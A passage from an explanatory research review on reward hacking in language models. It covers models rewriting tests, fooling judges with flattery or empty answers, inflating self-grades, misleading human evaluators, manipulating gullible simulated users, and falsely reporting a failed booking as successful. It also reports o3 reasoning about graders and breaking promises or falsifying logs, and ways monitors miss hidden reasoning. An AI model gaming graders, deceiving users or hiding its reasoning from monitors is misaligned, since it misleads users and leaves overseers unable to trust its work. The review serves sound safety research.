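Reinforcement learning may make a model more inclined to exploit graders it has never seen. In Thaman's tests, DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models share an architecture and initial training, after which V3 learned mainly from examples and R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because everything after the initial training differs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard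 tasks, although their training also included reinforcement learning.

Small differences in Thaman's results are not reliable. He reports a rate of 0.4% for one type of task, which requires more than 200 observations, but he describes only about 60 per type. The gap between 0.6% and 13.9% is probably too large for this discrepancy to matter.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks with exploitable graders. They did the same with versions of the model that had first been trained in particular rules or values. This earlier training did not stop the models from learning to exploit the graders.

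Models can also learn an exploit without any change to their weights. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory that persisted between games, and could find the hidden solution if they looked for it. They often needed several games to discover this exploit, and after using it once they almost always used it again. The onset formula doesn't apply here because the memory carried the discovery from one game to the next.

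### What remains when the grader changes

Beigi and colleagues changed the grader partway through training, when Qwen2.5-Coder-14B was exploiting it in about 40% of its answers. When they blocked two of the three known exploits, the model moved to the remaining one, which after 60 steps accounted for 85 to 91% of its exploiting answers. When they instead switched to a complete set of tests that the exploits could not pass, exploiting fell to 3%.

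After 80 steps with the complete tests, the researchers brought back the flawed grader. Exploiting returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Throughout, the model could still recognise and explain the exploits when asked directly. However, the quick return is weak evidence that knowledge of the grader guided the model, because exploiting restarted from a high rate of 3%. In the two-action example, reaching 25% takes about 38 steps from 3% and about 380 from 0.3%.

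The test problems in *Steering RL Training* used ten function names that differed from the one in training. The trained models still exploited the grader, so they had not simply memorised a name.

Wu and Tang's results come closest to the test for habit described earlier, in which updates stop and the link between action and reward changes. After training with write access to the tests, Phi-4-mini faced new LeetCode problems without it, so rewriting the tests had no effect. It solved 1.2% of them, compared with 15.2% for a copy that never had write access in training. It could still write code, since it solved 57.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a different coding benchmark, compared with 68.2% for the copy. It probably kept rewriting tests when a problem resembled those in its training. Either habit or ignorance could explain this, because the model apparently wasn't told in the prompt that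 its access was gone. Researchers could distinguish the two by telling the model that its edits no longer affect the score.

### Penalising exploits during training

Wu and Tang's remedy uses the model's internal activations. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none of them about coding. One sentence in each pair described taking an illegitimate shortcut, and the other was as similar as possible but honest. The average difference between the activations for 60 of these pairs gives a direction:

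d = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the shortcut sentence and the honest one, and N is the number of pairs. Each of the model's answers gets a score, h · d, which measures how far its activations h point in the direction d. This score distinguished answers that rewrote the tests from other answers with an AUC of 0.97. Scores for directions representing unrelated qualities, such as formality, had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.57.

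During training, the method compares each answer's score with those of the other answers to the same prompt. If it is z standard deviations above the average, the reward r becomes:

r′ = r · (1 − λσ(z))

Answers at or below the average keep their full reward. Wu and Tang describe the change as a discount, but at their chosen strength of λ = 2 it makes the reward negative whenever z is positive, because σ(z) is then above one half. For example, an answer with a full reward of 3.5 and a z of 1 gets about −1.6.

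The table compares this method with others. The researchers gave the models write access when measuring how often the models rewrote tests, but not when measuring how many problems they solved.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: rewrote tests | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: rewrote tests | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write access, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Suppressing the direction as the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
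| Penalty from another language model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty from the shortcut direction | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No write access | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The penalty from the shortcut direction did best of the three remedies, though a penalty from an ordinary language model did almost as well at reducing test rewriting. Neither did nearly as well as training without write access. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than their method.

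In *Steering RL Training*, a penalty based on a perfect detector held the rate of exploitation close to zero. Leaving the detected answers out of the update was slightly less effective. The detector did not count correct answers as exploits when they also interfered with the tests, so those answers kept earning reward and became more common. Some models also learned to exploit flaws in less accurate detectors, as the block-pushing agents did in simulation.

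Telling a model not to cheat is a less reliable remedy. When Khalifa and colleagues instructed a model not to modify the tests, both cheating and honest performance fell. With the stricter wording, the model stopped solving puzzles altogether. Prime Intellect told its smallest model not to write about metals or metallic colours while a hidden reward favoured the word "silver". The word came to dominate the model's output after 41 steps, compared with 64 without the instruction, possibly because the instruction made related words more likely.

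### Locking the grader

A locked grader computes the score with code that the agent can't change. In the two-action formula, this makes the reward gap for tampering zero or negative, so training no longer makes tampering more common.

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how protecting the evaluation code affects tampering by agents that improve machine-learning programs. The agents were two small language models, TinyLlama and Qwen, which the researchers did not train on these tasks. The prompt asked for a better score and did not suggest tampering. The agents edited the evaluation code in half of the episodes. When the system computed the score from an untouched copy kept elsewhere, successful tampering fell to zero. Episodes with this protection took 25 to 31% longer, while those of a control agent that made no edits took about 2% longer.

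The rate of 0.5 may not describe a typical agent. Atinafu and Cohen ran two agent designs equally often, and the rate was the same for both language models. It would also be 0.5 if one design edited the evaluation code in every run and the other never did. Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to that code as an attempt, whatever its purpose.

The lock protects only the computation of the score. In a separate test, a scripted attacker could still train on the hidden test data when only the evaluator was locked. Blocking access to that data during training stopped this, but alone it left the evaluator open to tampering, so stopping both attacks required both measures. The language-model agents never tried to read the hidden data during training.

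Thaman combined several protections, including stricter checks, protected files and less access to information that the task didn't require. Shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases, while task success hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). He expects protections like these to become less effective as models find subtler exploits.

### Did the researchers plant the result?

In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately gave the model a way to change or exploit the grader, and in several they also gave it a hint. Wu and Tang gave their models write access, Denison and colleagues built a series of tasks that led towards tampering, and MacDiarmid and colleagues described the exploits in documents. A sceptic could reasonably say that these models found only what researchers had set up for them to find.

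However, models did not always learn the exploits planted for them. EleutherAI saw little exploitation even after including clues, six of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* did not use a visible exploit, and the GPT-OSS models did not use what they had learned from documents.

Some of the openings also resemble ordinary mistakes. Khalifa and colleagues point out that other researchers have documented the same kind of write access in real training systems. Their own data was contaminated by cheating answers that o4-mini produced without being asked to. Thaman says that he added no deliberate weaknesses and followed the common practice of keeping test files where the agent can read them. Golechha and colleagues note that developers may already be unintentionally training models on documents about reward hacking.

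A more serious problem is that researchers adjusted their experiments until models exploited the grader. Golechha and colleagues switched to harder problems and increased exploration. After its Qwen3 models learned so little, EleutherAI chose to concentrate on GPT-OSS models, which had generalised exploits more readily in fine-tuning. Models would therefore probably take longer than the published onset times to learn exploits in a training environment that had not been adjusted to produce them.

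The objection is weaker against comparisons within a single experiment. Removing the cheating examples, limiting the reward for honest work or locking the evaluator changed the result while either the exploitable flaw or the task stayed the same. Those effects are real even if someone planted the flaw. To estimate how often training finds an exploit without a planted flaw, researchers would need to examine a representative sample of ordinary training environments, including those where nothing went wrong.

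## Training experiments in which the evaluator is a person or the model itself

Developers can block the agent's access to a code grader, but a judge has to read what the agent writes. A judge here means a person or language model that grades an answer by forming an opinion of it. Some of what the agent writes may make the answer sound better without making it better, so the agent can influence its reward through ordinary output, with no access to files or code.

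*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict what a computer environment would display next, with a second model judging the predictions. It reports that such a model can learn to raise its score by praising its own prediction without making it more accurate. This exploits a weakness in the judge's standards but does not change the judge. Flattery that changes a supervisor's opinions is closer to reward tampering.

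### Which weaknesses training finds

Some model judges accept answers that contain no work at all, such as a bare claim to be correct. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which kind of empty answer a model would exploit first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with a judge's verdict as its only reward. For each kind of empty answer they calculated an exposure, the number of times per training step that it should earn a reward:

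exposure = N · p · F

The exposure of a given form of answer is N × p × F, where N is the number of answers the model writes per step, p is the share of them that take that form, and F is how often the judge accepts it. If the model writes 256 answers per step, a form that it uses 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. A form used 0.5% of the time and accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2, so it should emerge later in training even though it is more likely to fool the judge.

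The model wrote empty answers on its own in only 19 of 174,760 attempts, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on data that included some. It then learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The form with the highest exposure took hold first in all 12, while the form that fooled the judge most often did so in only six. Control runs without the added examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps, so these crude tricks would probably be rare in a small model without this fine-tuning.

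The number of steps before a form took hold was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. The two-action formula for code graders gives the same relationship when an exploit is rare and honest answers earn little. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of all answers early in training. On easy problems they accepted almost two-thirds, so an accepted empty answer stood out less from its group and affected the model less.

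### When a model grades itself

Some developers have a model judge its own answers, which saves the cost of collecting labels. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with Qwen3-4B on school maths problems. Zhou had the model write several answers to each question without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. The model then judged its answers without seeing the correct one, and learned to prefer those it had accepted.

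Training on the judge's verdicts raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed, so rewarding the judge's verdicts had caused it to widen. The gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, which limits the problem for more accurate models. When the model was allowed to reason, it got 84% of the problems right and the gap was only about 9 percentage points.

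The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges not used in the training. A Gemma model accepted 92% of them, up from 76%, and a Llama model accepted 57%, up from 48%. A panel of three judges from different model families, which had to agree unanimously, accepted more than half. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the model learned to satisfy all three judges, and a larger judge outside the panel also accepted its wrong answers more often.

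Making the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the model's was a better remedy. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when Zhou just told it to recompute the result. This works only if the judge can solve the problem, and on a coding task it made the weakest judge slightly worse. Chance also affects the results, since when a Gemma model served as both writer and judge, its acceptance rate rose significantly in only three of five runs.

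Zhou's model could raise its reward only by writing answers that it would itself accept. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) let models set the reward directly. The model graded each of its answers between 0 and 1, and in one condition that grade was the reward. In another condition the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of the answer. Any difference between the conditions must therefore come from letting the grade set the reward.

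One study trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with REINFORCE and measured grade inflation, the average grade a model gave itself minus its average accuracy. When the grade set the reward, inflation reached about 0.92 for summarising news articles and about 0.20 for classifying film reviews. When the reward ignored the grade, inflation was about 0.55 for summaries and near zero or negative for film reviews and arithmetic. On summaries, Llama's self-awarded reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. A model that never graded itself reached an accuracy of about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still reached an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can learn to do a task while also learning to inflate its grades.

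The 0.55 may be a poor measure of the model's honesty, because the researchers scored summaries by their overlap with a reference text, and a good summary in different words can score low. A model that reasonably graded such a summary at 0.75 would appear to be inflating its grades. The difference between 0.92 and 0.55 is better evidence, because both conditions used the same measure. Once the reward ignores the grade, inflating the grade does not increase the model's reward, as with the office robot's unread log.

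### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training has a similar effect on human judges. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to predict people's ratings, then uses it to reward the language model.

The researchers trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They used two reward models, one based on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from users of a chatbot comparison site. They trained another language model to write programs. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programs, so they based the reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks that people made in a pilot study.

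The researchers then hired people to evaluate answers from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know which model had produced an answer.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers judged correct |
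|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. With the first reward, the evaluators did worse than chance at choosing between the two possible answers. They used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't being lazy. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flaws in the reward caused the effect.

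After training, the question-answering model defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence for them. The programs became harder to read, and incorrect programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. Wen and colleagues suggest the model may have learned to predict such tests. A simpler explanation is that a program rewarded for passing two simple tests will often pass other simple tests.

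These results apply to evaluators under time pressure. The evaluators had three minutes to check passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, and the study did not vary the time limit or their skill.

### Learning which users can be swayed

The models in that study had no information about the individuals who would judge them, but a chatbot often has some about its users, and different users may reward different replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Each round of training made replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely.

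In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful. The researchers made some of the users "gameable", meaning that they gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them, while the others preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with a description of the user, which suggested that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

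Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to behave appropriately with the vast majority of the others. When the trained model received two almost identical descriptions that differed only in the user's character traits, it encouraged the gameable user and gave the other one appropriate advice. The model still learned to target gameable users when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

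If the model had encouraged every user, it would have pleased 2 in 100 and displeased the rest, so training would have discouraged this. Once the model's replies depended on the description, it could encourage the 2% without losing approval from anyone else. It learned from the ratings, without being told, which descriptions went with users who rewarded encouragement.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from learning this lie, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Mixing in ordinary safety training didn't help much in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, which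 could give developers false confidence.

Language models played the users in these experiments, and they may have rewarded replies that few people would. Williams and colleagues accept that the simulated feedback doesn't represent most users, but argue that a small minority who respond this way would be enough. They say repeatedly releasing such models to real people would be costly and perhaps unethical. They also point to Wen and colleagues' results with real evaluators, whom they consider harder to exploit because the model knew nothing about them.

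*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users of a chatbot service often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The service's developers decided not to use these ratings directly as a reward in reinforcement learning because they judged them too easy to exploit.

So real feedback can be gamed, but it is less clear whether a model could identify susceptible users from ordinary conversation. The simulated users had descriptions written to convey the relevant traits, and the same prompts shaped all the gameable users' responses. Real people give weaker clues and rate less consistently, so the share of vulnerable users needed in practice may not be 2%.

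### A model of the evaluator or a persuasive style

A model could learn to win a judge's approval by representing the judge and working out what the judge will reward, or training could simply strengthen a convincing style. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as reward-seeking only if it reasons about the judge in this way.

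Africa and Ting's results could occur without the model representing an evaluator, since reinforcement alone would make high grades more common. In the studies by Zhou and by Wen and colleagues, the wrong answers convinced judges not involved in training. This suggests that the model learned a generally persuasive style, although a model that represented a typical reader could produce the same result.

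*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides more direct evidence for a learned rule. Yue and Vance trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training, the Llama model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. In another experiment, they manually changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers, and refusals on new questions rose from 5% to 90%.

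Llama seems to have learned a crude rule about a kind of question. Across four strict judges, it refused to give 62 to 95% of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted. It should have given those answers if it had learned to predict the judge's verdicts accurately. The form of an answer also carried over to new questions. When a grader rewarded long answers, models gave longer answers to these questions in all eight runs.

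In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) examined whether models recognise their own false claims. A model acting as prosecutor was allowed to use only the evidence supplied, and its reward depended on how far it moved a model juror towards conviction. When the juror was initially sceptical, training raised the number of fabricated claims from about one per game to more than six.

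The model also became worse at recognising its fabrications when asked about them. The researchers then trained it to detect them almost perfectly, but it still used misleading and coercive tactics about as often as before. Knowing that a claim is false therefore isn't enough to stop a model from making it. These tests measured the model's knowledge of the evidence but not its knowledge of the juror.

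Of these designs, the matched users in Williams and colleagues' experiment come closest to separating a model of the evaluator from a persuasive style. The model's advice changed when a trait of the user giving feedback changed but their situation did not, which a single persuasive style can't explain. But the model may only have learned to encourage users whose descriptions contained certain cues, without predicting how they would react.

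The model's written reasoning doesn't show which it was doing. In a version of the experiment where 10% of users were gameable, the model usually justified harmful advice as being good for the user, and Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how it chose its reply. Models may well be able to predict an evaluator's reaction. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) found that language models could approximate a judge's scores for their own answers before being trained to do so.

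A better test, like the one proposed for the office robot, would stop training on ratings, keep the description of the user the same, and change only what the model believes that user rewards. The model's advice should then change only if the model is predicting the user's reaction. Højmark and colleagues apply this idea to graders by training copies of a model on documents that describe opposite grader preferences.

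## Studies of frontier models during and after training

Most of the language models in the experiments so far were small, and researchers had often arranged for them to find a particular weakness. AI companies also study frontier models, the most capable models of their time, while training them on the tasks used to build commercial products. These studies can show whether training makes such a model think about its grader more often, and whether this changes its behavior.

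A model can know about a grader without knowing how to influence it. Most of the evidence on frontier models concerns whether they know that a grader exists or what they believe it rewards. Much less concerns whether they know that their actions could change the grader or the information it receives.

### Reasoning about graders in o3

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) analysed what the company's model o3 wrote while working out its answers. They used checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points during reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities, before any safety training.

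The researchers were looking for metagaming, which means reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. The word comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move in it. A model playing a factory's record-keeper is metagaming if it reasons about how a program will score its reply. This counts even if the model doesn't decide whether it is in training or in a test, or is wrong about what earns a high score.

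The released o3 sometimes remarked that a task looked like a test of alignment, that is, of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced these remarks through training. The share of samples containing them rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests, although the model had not trained on such tests, and stayed at zero in tests of engineering skill. Metagaming in general, as measured by a program that monitored the reasoning, rose in both kinds of test.

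In a test called Log Falsification, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Longer reasoning, which gives a model more chances to mention a grader, therefore does not seem to explain the increase. When researchers asked the model afterwards, it had not become significantly better at telling tests from real use, so it seems simply to have become more inclined to think about tests.

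Another comparison shows that the incentives mattered. In a question-answering test, the prompt tells the model that it is being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation became more common in this test over training. The increase did not appear in a second version, where scoring *below* the threshold blocks deployment, so the model has no reason to underperform. If the increase had come from a stock phrase that the model picked up in training, it should have appeared in both versions.

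A search for obvious words such as "grader" would have missed much of the model's reasoning about evaluation. The model came to use words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be judging it, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to spot them. It also wrote "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for almost anything to do with evaluation.

Successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training tasks over this period, so the rise did not come from the spread of an exploit like those in the code-grader experiments. Thinking about a grader can also help with honest work, for instance by reminding a programmer to handle cases that hidden tests might cover, so training could have strengthened the habit without rewarding any hacks.

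More metagaming also did not lead to consistently better or worse behaviour. In one test, the model fills in a survey about its wish for power and must then give a copy to a safety board. It reasoned increasingly about oversight as training went on, but it ended up taking misaligned actions, such as changing its answers for the board, about as often as before. A model can correctly recognise an alignment test and still wrongly guess that the grader rewards obeying a harmful instruction.

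### What changed after safety training

In Log Falsification, the model must record readings, some of which exceed a required limit. Honest records bring penalties, and the prompt strongly pushes the model towards a goal that honesty would obstruct.

Metagaming in this test fell from 54.9% of samples at a late checkpoint of capabilities training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest two explanations. The model may have learned to keep honest records for the reasons its developers intended, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight while those thoughts continued to guide its actions. The researchers were still working on a way to distinguish between the two.

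In another test, a model faces an impossible programming task and may falsely report that it has finished. Metagaming hardly changed there, going from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the question-answering test, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A model that had learned never to write about oversight would not have produced these results. The model could still have learned to leave out such thoughts in settings that resembled its safety training, so the hidden version of the explanation is still possible for Log Falsification.

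Metagaming was rare in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and in about 0.03% of replies in a sample from ChatGPT. The two rates can't be compared because they count different units and come from different models. They also exclude any cases the automatic monitor didn't flag for review. The model showed no awareness that it was in real use in any of the confirmed cases.

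The detailed analysis covers one model and five tests, which the researchers chose for technical convenience. More recent training runs at OpenAI also showed rising metagaming. A larger problem is that what a model writes about a grader may differ from what guides its actions. Researchers have to change a model's beliefs about a grader to learn whether those beliefs affect its actions.

### A hint about reward

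The simplest way to measure reward-seeking is to put a statement about reward in the prompt. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a user asks for a random odd number, but the prompt also contains an apparently stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewards even numbers. A late o3 checkpoint disregarded the user's request and answered 4.

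*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports many variations on this test, with the numbers reversed so that an odd answer follows the hint. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3, even when the researchers reworded the instructions. This held when the label was "score" or "grade" instead of "reward", but not when it was "cost" or "loss". When the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it.

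Explicit warnings reduced this behaviour but did not end it. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt called this misaligned and unwanted, or when the prompt contained a threat that a person would read its reasoning. In some of the cases with the threat, it reasoned that the threat was a bluff.

These results bear on the dispute over whether training produces agents that aim at reward, since the model had to choose between the stated task and a described reward. But a model may take a conspicuous hint as part of the puzzle it is supposed to solve. The released o3's lower rate is also hard to interpret, because some of its restraint may depend on suspecting a test. One author notes in the comments below the post that when o3 ignores the hint, it often writes at length that it must be in an alignment test.

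In the same discussion, a reader and the author discussed why a model would follow such a hint. The reader argued that only a model that wants reward for the present task would do so, because a model with a hidden long-term aim would avoid exposing itself. The author replied that the model's reasoning was too convoluted to show its motive, and that a model might correctly expect no serious consequences from being caught in a toy test.

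### Changing the belief through training

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, warn that when a prompt states a grader's preference, a capable model may recognise this as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. In one example they selected, a model sided with the user because it thought graders would reward that. The researchers therefore wrote articles, memos and textbook pages in which a grader has a certain preference, and trained a model to predict that text, as in ordinary pretraining. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on it, because the trained model might then have merely copied the behaviour.

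They wanted to measure reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. For most of the work they used harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, or whether to build a Python list with a one-line "comprehension" or a longer loop.

Evidence from a single set of documents turned out to be misleading. A model that starts using double quotes after reading that the grader rewards them may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like double quotes, because a grader would normally reflect what users want. Højmark and colleagues call the second possibility belief transfer. They observed it in models they had deliberately trained to please one authority. One such model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must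 support EU law, and switched to comprehensions.

The solution was to set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model reads that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite. A second copy reads the reverse. The measure is:

gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, users prefer f)

R is the share of answers in style f. Suppose f is double quotes, which the first copy uses in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%. The gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the model followed users instead, the gap would be negative. If the documents made both copies use double quotes more often simply by mentioning them, the two increases would cancel out in the gap.

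When averaging over several styles, the researchers used log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), instead of R. A style that already appears in nearly every answer can't become much more common, so a difference in percentage points would understate the change. Rises from 50% to 60% and from 90% to 93% both multiply the odds by about 1.5, so they are about the same size in log-odds.

### Growth over the o3 run

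Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. Besides the preferences of the grader and users, the documents described the preferences of OpenAI's leadership and the provisions of a fictional EU law. The law served as a control because a coding model has little reason to follow it. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested all 144 copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

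The average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader was paired with the users, the leadership or the EU law. The gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clearest in short Python exercises and in a task about keeping a promise, while the evidence for it was mixed in two other sets of tasks.

The growth might have occurred because later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better. The flat results for the other pairs are only partial evidence against this, because a model that gives equal weight to users and the leadership would show no gap between them however well it had learned the documents. The researchers also examined this explanation separately, along with longer reasoning and several others, and found that none adequately accounted for the growth.

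Reinforcement of a fixed habit can't easily explain the gap, because the two copies came from the same checkpoint and neither was rewarded for its choice of quotation marks. They differed in what they had read about the two authorities' preferences. This is close to the test proposed earlier for the office robot, in which engineers change the link between action and score without rewarding any new behaviour.

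### Honesty when the grader rewards something else

Because quotation marks matter little, Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing a task no matter what, and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, these preferences are swapped. In the test, Broken Promises Coding, the model is asked to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs for its task.

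| Checkpoint | Broke its promise: grader rewards completion | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. In one example, which the researchers chose as a clear case, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership would treat any broken promise as a failure. It then considered whether the grader would pass an honest answer, decided that the unit tests would fail, made a promise, and later broke it.

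The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so reading that the grader rewards completion changed little. Reading that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly keep its promise. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that reading so much text about honesty made the model generally more honest. Comparing the two copies removes that shared effect, but the individual percentages don't show how a model that hadn't read the documents would behave.

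The researchers also tested the copies on Log Falsification, and the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one. Whether the late checkpoint falsified the record depended heavily on what it had read about the grader. This is better evidence than the model's written reasoning could provide, because the researchers changed the belief and then observed the behaviour.

### Checking the measure on models with known aims

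To check that the method doesn't always point to the grader, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. One was trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version showed gaps in favour of the authority it had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader.

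A more independent check used models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with unit tests, and that had learned to pass by changing the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour on the choice between comprehensions and loops rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the version trained by Redwood. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to reward hack more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

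The documents did not mention the exploit these models had learned. Learning only a trick with test files should not change how a model builds lists, so the larger gap suggests that training on an exploitable grader also made the model more responsive to what graders reward. Kimi's change may have been small partly because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, and a different company made Kimi.

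The method took a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results. If it found no gap in a new model, researchers could not be sure whether the model was indifferent to its grader or had failed to absorb the documents. Models sometimes recalled the documents when questioned but not while working, particularly in more complex tasks. A future model might also notice that someone had planted the belief. The evidence that reward-seeking grew comes from a single training run, at checkpoints without safety training, so it doesn't measure reward-seeking in the released o3.

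### Grader awareness in activations

A model may think about its grader without writing about it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes a search for such thoughts in the model's activations. The researchers sampled tens of thousands of reinforcement learning episodes and picked fifty random tokens from the model's own text in each. They used a natural language autoencoder to translate the activations at those tokens into short English descriptions, and another Claude model judged whether each description was about a grader.

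About 5% of the episodes showed grader awareness that the prompt had not suggested and the model never put into words. A further check classified the awareness as exploitative in 0.5% of all episodes, meaning that the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader instead of meeting the intended goal. Some of the episodes in that 0.5% had prompts that mentioned grading.

Sampling only fifty tokens can miss awareness, and it can also magnify errors. If the tool reports a grader at a share q of all tokens, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of the fifty raises a flag is:

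P = 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

When q is 1%, this chance is about 40%, so most episodes with awareness that sparse would go unnoticed. When q is 0.1%, the chance is about 5%. If a single flag were enough to count an episode, a tool that wrongly described one token in a thousand as grader-related could produce a figure like the one for Opus 4.8 without any real awareness. Anthropic has some confidence from other early experiments that the awareness was not just an artifact of the tool, but does not trust the method to give precise rates.

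Some cases also appeared in Opus 4.8's written reasoning early in training. When it had to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed, instead of asking the user what to do, it speculated that the grader's clock might be set earlier. Anthropic saw no clear instances of such open reasoning in the final model, whose outward behaviour was better overall than its predecessors'.

### From awareness to behaviour

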